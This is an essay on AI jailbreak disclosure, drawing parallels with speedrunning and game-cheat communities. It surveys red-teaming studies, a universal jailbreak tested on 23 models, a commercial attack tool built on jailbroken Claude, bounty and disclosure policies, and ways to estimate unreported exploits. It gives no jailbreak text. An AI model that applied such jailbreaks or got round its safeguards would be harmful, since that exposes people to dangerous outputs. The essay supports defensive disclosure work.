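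Recognition may matter less to speedrunners than this suggests. For *Why Speed Matters*, Escobar-Lamanna (2019) interviewed seven speedrunners and expected to hear about world records and leaderboards, but nobody mentioned them. Some talked about improving their own times, and one said that people are generally excited to see their times beaten. Another said that shared guides help newcomers start and let the best runners go further. The sample is small, and asking about speedrunning groups makes answers about cooperation more likely. Still, people who enjoy solving a problem together have a reason to share a glitch even when it earns them no record.

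Cheaters also form communities. *A Community-based Investigation of Cheating in Online Multiplayer Games* (Cho, 2023) draws on 88 interviews with players and experts who knew these groups. Cho found cooperation and camaraderie among cheaters, but also conflict, gatekeeping and abuse of newcomers. The communities include cheat developers, sellers, testers and people who make videos about cheats. A video can teach viewers to install and use a cheat without revealing how it avoids detection. Cho also mentions "crackers", who take cheat software apart to analyse it, so a seller has reason to hide how the software works from customers as well as from the game company.

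### How speedrunners caught a false run

A video of a run does not prove that the player followed the rules. In 2020, a popular streamer called Dream submitted a run of the building game *Minecraft* that took fifth place on the game's leaderboard. Nothing in the video looked wrong, but other players noticed that he had been remarkably lucky in his recent streams.

To finish *Minecraft*, a runner needs two items that the game hands out at random. The leaderboard's volunteer moderators counted how often Dream received each one in six of his streams, and published their calculations in *Dream Investigation Results* (2020). He received one item in 42 of 262 trades, but the expected number was 12 at the game's odds of about 4.7%. He received the other from 211 of 305 defeated enemies, but the expected number was about 152 at odds of one in two. Even after allowing for the possibility that they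 had picked out an unusually lucky series of streams from among many runners, the moderators put the chance of such luck at one in 7.5 trillion, and they rejected the run.

Dream denied cheating and published a reply by an anonymous statistician, which the moderators answered in public. In May 2021 he admitted that his game had been running a modification that changed the odds, though he said he had not realised it at the time. Anyone could recount the items or dispute the statistics, because the streams and calculations were public. The evidence came largely from attempts that never reached the leaderboard. One of Escobar-Lamanna's interviewees said that without live streaming, people would see only the best runs.

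People who claim to have a jailbreak cannot prove it this way as easily, because a full demonstration would contain both a working method and a dangerous answer. If they leave those out, outsiders have to trust either them or someone who has tested the jailbreak privately.

### Who attacks AI models

Early research on people who try to make language models misbehave described a hobby much like glitch hunting. Inie, Stray and Derczynski (2025) interviewed 28 of them for *Summon a Demon and Bind It*. The interviewees were motivated mainly by curiosity and fun, though some also worried about the harm the models might do, and they relied heavily on one another's ideas. The study defined the activity as non-malicious, so it provides little evidence about criminals, who would also be less likely to agree to an interview.

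In *Do Anything Now*, Shen and colleagues (2024) collected 1,405 jailbreaks that people had shared online between December 2022 and December 2023, and sorted them into 131 communities. As in later contests, a few people did much of the work, with 28 accounts refining their jailbreaks over more than 100 days. Five of the jailbreaks worked 95% of the time on the models then behind ChatGPT. The oldest of the five had been online for more than 240 days, so publishing a jailbreak did not guarantee that it would be fixed quickly.

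That is still true of some companies' models. In September 2025, Rich Barton-Cooper, a researcher at the AI safety organisation MATS, realised that a tool for generating training data could be turned into a universal jailbreak. Getting it to work on one model took two or three hours. Barton-Cooper's *from safety research prompt to cross model universal* (2026) covers 23 models from seven providers and 179 harmful requests. The jailbreak succeeded 84% to 100% of the time on the nine most vulnerable models, although every technique in it had been public for years. It never worked on three of Anthropic's newer models but always worked on an older one, Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

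The motives have also become more varied. *Russian Hacker Turns Jailbroken Claude Into Pentest Platform* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that a Russian-speaking hacker known as Trim built a commercial tool on jailbroken Claude models for attacking computer systems. The business resembles selling game cheats. Selling a finished tool instead of the jailbreak's text lets the seller keep the text hidden, so buyers cannot pass it on.

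Other people publish exploits at once and build a reputation that way. The best known calls himself Pliny the Liberator. When OpenAI released its open-weight GPT-OSS models in August 2025, it also offered $500,000 in a contest for reports of new risks. Dataconomy's *new openai models are jailbreaked on day 1* (2025) reports that Pliny instead announced a jailbreak publicly. A private report could have helped OpenAI with later models, but it could not have protected the copies people had already downloaded.

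### What happens to a report

Software companies have long invited outsiders to report faults. In September 2025, *From bugs to bypasses*, written by Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) with the National Cyber Security Centre, considered whether AI companies could do the same for jailbreaks and broadly favoured the idea. Professional Security reports that the agencies proposed separate bounty and disclosure programmes, drawing partly on AISI's experience judging a Gray Swan contest.

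The agencies want each programme to have a clear definition of success and reports that staff can track and reproduce. They advise developers to deal with known weaknesses before inviting reports of new ones. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Supports Public Disclosure for AI Safeguard Bypass Threats*, they warned that sorting reports could take a lot of work and that a programme does not in itself make a model safer. They left open how to judge severity, how public a programme should be, and what to do about attacks that transfer between companies' models.

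*Mind the Gap* (2024) is more pessimistic, and argues that adapting existing reporting methods to AI security is "doomed to fail". One reason it gives is that nobody has settled who owns a vulnerability. If the same jailbreak works on five companies' models, it is unclear which company should coordinate the response. This is a good objection to each company running its own programme, but a weaker one to a shared programme, because security organisations already coordinate repairs when ordinary software faults affect several companies.

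*Measuring the Vulnerability Disclosure Policies of AI Vendors* (Piao, Li and Woods, 2025) examined 264 companies and found that 36% offered no way to report a vulnerability. Only 18% explicitly mentioned risks specific to AI.

The leading developers do only slightly better, according to *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026). The table shows the situation as the paper described it in August 2026.

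| Developer | How an outsider could report a jailbreak | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Bounty for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | The company must accept the researcher, who must keep all findings secret |
| Anthropic, same subjects | Bounty | Same conditions, which continue after a repair unless Anthropic consents |
| Anthropic, cyberattacks | Open programme for Claude Fable 5 | No payment, and researchers must agree the timing of publication |
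| Google | Feedback buttons and a legal complaint form in its products | No way to describe the method, no promise of action |
| SpaceXAI | Email address | No promise of a reply |
| Meta | No specific route | Its vulnerability programme excludes jailbreaks |

Google has said that a disclosure programme is the wrong answer because fixing these problems takes long-term work across several disciplines. Barton-Cooper and Gleave reply that developers can sometimes block a whole class of jailbreaks using a few examples. Even if repairs do take that long, Google could accept a description of the method.

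In October 2025, Barton-Cooper emailed SpaceXAI, then called xAI, about the universal jailbreak and included redacted evidence of instructions for a chemical weapon. The company sent only an automated response. Later Grok models resisted the jailbreak much better when Barton-Cooper tested them, and Grok 4.5 gave only one partly complete harmful answer. The company may have acted on the email, or it may have improved its safeguards for other reasons, but it gave Barton-Cooper no way to know whether the report had been useful. Some other developers released new models with the same weakness.

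Because of the non-disclosure agreements, a researcher who reports a jailbreak through one company's bounty may not be free to warn another company whose model is also vulnerable. Companies also decide for themselves how serious a report is, often by private criteria, and admitting that someone has found a universal jailbreak is bad publicity.

A company may prefer not to receive reports. Legal scholars have warned that a written record of a known risk could help someone who later sues the company for negligence. This gives companies a motive to ignore reports, but it does not show that any did so for that reason. An overworked safety team might also ignore reports, and outsiders could not tell the difference.

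### Legal protection

Testing a model for harmful answers usually breaks the provider's terms of use, whatever the tester's purpose. Many software companies offer a "safe harbour", a promise not to take action against researchers who follow certain rules. Barton-Cooper and Gleave point out that this promise may not cover people who test for jailbreaks, because companies often exclude jailbreaks from the programmes it applies to. A researcher who honestly reports a jailbreak could then lose their account or face a harsher penalty.

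HackerOne's *Response to UK Secure AI Infrastructure Call for Information* (2026) urges the British government to support strong protection for good-faith researchers. HackerOne runs bounty programmes for other companies, so it would gain if more researchers were willing to take part. Its request is still reasonable, because terms of use may deter careful academics but are unlikely to deter criminals.

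Wider protection would also have a drawback, because criminals would claim to be researchers if that were enough to avoid a ban. A provider could reduce this risk by protecting only people who register beforehand, test from a named account and report what they find within a few days. These conditions would exclude people who find a jailbreak by accident, so the provider would also need an ordinary reporting form.

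### When to publish

Keeping a working jailbreak secret keeps it from people who could not have found it themselves. Barton-Cooper and Gleave mention reports that the terrorist group Boko Haram trains members to use jailbreaks. Even a list of vulnerable models can help an attacker choose a target, and Barton-Cooper worried about this before publishing results for the 23 models. The published version leaves out the text of the jailbreak and most details of how its parts fit together.

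Keeping an exploit secret protects people less if others are likely to find it too. Pliny independently developed a jailbreak similar to Barton-Cooper's shortly after Barton-Cooper's discovery. This is only one case, but keeping Barton-Cooper's version private did not stop someone else from finding the idea. Publication also lets customers and governments compare companies, and it puts pressure on a company that has ignored a private warning.

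In June 2026, the US government responded to a jailbreak by ordering Anthropic to stop foreign nationals from using Claude Fable 5 and a more restricted model, Claude Mythos 5. To comply, Anthropic had to disable both models for all customers, as Willison (2026) reported. Anthropic described the jailbreak as potentially "narrow" and not universal. It has since opened its programme for reporting cyber jailbreaks, which gives researchers more freedom to publish than its bounty for weapons jailbreaks does. Barton-Cooper and Gleave attribute this difference to outside pressure, because they see no reason to think cyberattacks are the graver risk. But if one jailbreak can get a product taken off the market, a company also has a stronger motive to dispute reports or keep them quiet.

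In computer security, researchers compromise between secrecy and immediate publication by giving the maker a few months to repair a fault before they publish it. Since 1988, the CERT Coordination Center has passed reports to the affected companies and arranged these delays. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want a similar body for AI that would warn every affected developer at the same time, grade jailbreaks by a common standard, pay the finders, and publish figures on how long repairs take. Their proposal would suit organisations like theirs, since Gleave runs FAR.AI, which tests models professionally. But it would also remove the main faults of the present system, above all the rule that a company can keep a finding secret forever.

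A coordinator would need reports that staff can check without long correspondence. Stanford CRFM's *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* (2025) proposes a standard form that identifies the system, explains how to reproduce the flaw, and states how often the bad output appears. The frequency matters because a model can give different answers to the same prompt. If a jailbreak works one time in 20, an engineer who tries it ten times has about a 60% chance of never seeing it work (0.95<sup>10</sup>) and may wrongly dismiss the report.

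In July 2026, researchers from several American universities released FLARE-AI, a tool that sends reports about AI systems to the CERT Coordination Center but can't force developers to respond. On 5 December 2026, iGuRu.gr's *Anthropic* (2026) reported a researcher's complaint that Anthropic was not answering emails about a jailbreak that still worked. The researcher and collaborators from CERT had described several exploits in July. The account gives only one side of a dispute, but if it is accurate, the involvement of an established security organisation was not enough to get an answer.

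Delaying publication also makes little sense for an open-weight model, because the developer can't fix copies that people already have. The best remaining reasons to wait are to give the developer time to improve its next model and to avoid giving a method to people who haven't yet found one.

### A jailbreak kept back

In July 2026, Pliny said he was withholding a jailbreak that worked on all the leading models. In August 2025, by contrast, he had announced his success against GPT-OSS almost at once. Nobody can confirm that a withheld jailbreak works without either the method or a report from someone who has tested it.

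Pliny's record makes the claim credible, but others sometimes dispute what he has achieved. In June he said he had bypassed Claude Fable 5's safeguards shortly after its launch. Anthropic replied that his examples did not prove a real jailbreak of the model's core safeguards, according to VPN Central's *Anthropic Disputes Claude Fable 5 Jailbreak Claims After Pliny Posts Alleged Bypass* (2026). An answer may look alarming in a screenshot without containing anything the company's filters are supposed to block.

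The claim is also compatible with FAR.AI's tests in the same month, which found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol and put the cost of finding one at over $14,000. FAR.AI used only fixed combinations of known techniques, so its result shows that successful attacks are rare within that set. It doesn't cover attacks that someone might find by trying a new idea or adjusting an old one hundreds of times.

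*Policy Pulse* (2026), a newsletter on security research, reported in July that the AI Security Institute (AISI) had found universal jailbreaks for cyberattacks in GPT-5.6 Sol within hours. AISI's specialists may have used methods outside FAR.AI's set, or OpenAI may have fixed the weaknesses before FAR.AI ran its tests. In February, AISI had announced an automated technique for generating universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. So even if one kind of search costs over $14,000, someone who already knows a better method could spend much less.

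The two claims may also refer to different things. A jailbreak that worked on every leading model, but on only half of the requests, would miss FAR.AI's 75% threshold and still justify much of what Pliny said. He may also have overestimated how well the jailbreak worked.

### Exploits nobody reports

The number of reports a company receives doesn't reliably show how many exploits its model has. A company with no reporting form may receive none, while one that pays well for reports and answers them promptly may receive hundreds, even if its model is safer.

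Comparing two separate searches can give a better estimate of how many kinds of jailbreak exist. Suppose people in a bounty programme find 40 kinds, and an independent team finds 30. If 12 of the team's 30 are already among the 40, the programme has apparently found about 40% of the kinds that exist, which suggests a total of about 100. The two searches would have found 58 kinds between them, leaving about 42 that neither had found. In general, if the searches find *n*<sub>1</sub> and *n*<sub>2</sub> kinds and have *m* in common, the total is about *n*<sub>1</sub>*n*<sub>2</sub>/*m*. Biologists use the same method to estimate how many fish live in a lake.

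That estimate would probably be too low, because both groups will tend to find the easier jailbreaks, which increases the overlap. Making the estimate would also require companies to compare findings that their agreements with researchers now keep separate. And it cannot show whether anyone is already using the 42.

The more people know about an exploit, the sooner it is likely to be revealed. Suppose each person who knows an exploit has a 2% chance each month of revealing it, independently of the others. With five people, the chance that it stays secret for a year is 0.98<sup>60</sup>, or about 30%. With 50 people, it is 0.98<sup>600</sup>, or practically zero. An exploit that has stayed hidden for years is therefore more likely to be held by a small group than sold in a large market.

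Keeping a jailbreak secret is also riskier on a hosted model than on a private copy. The provider may block the jailbreak by accident when it updates a filter, so the person keeping it has to check repeatedly that it still works, and each check leaves a record on the provider's computers. Someone who finds a jailbreak for an open-weight model can keep it indefinitely and test it in private. A lack of reports is therefore almost no evidence of how many exploits people have for these models.
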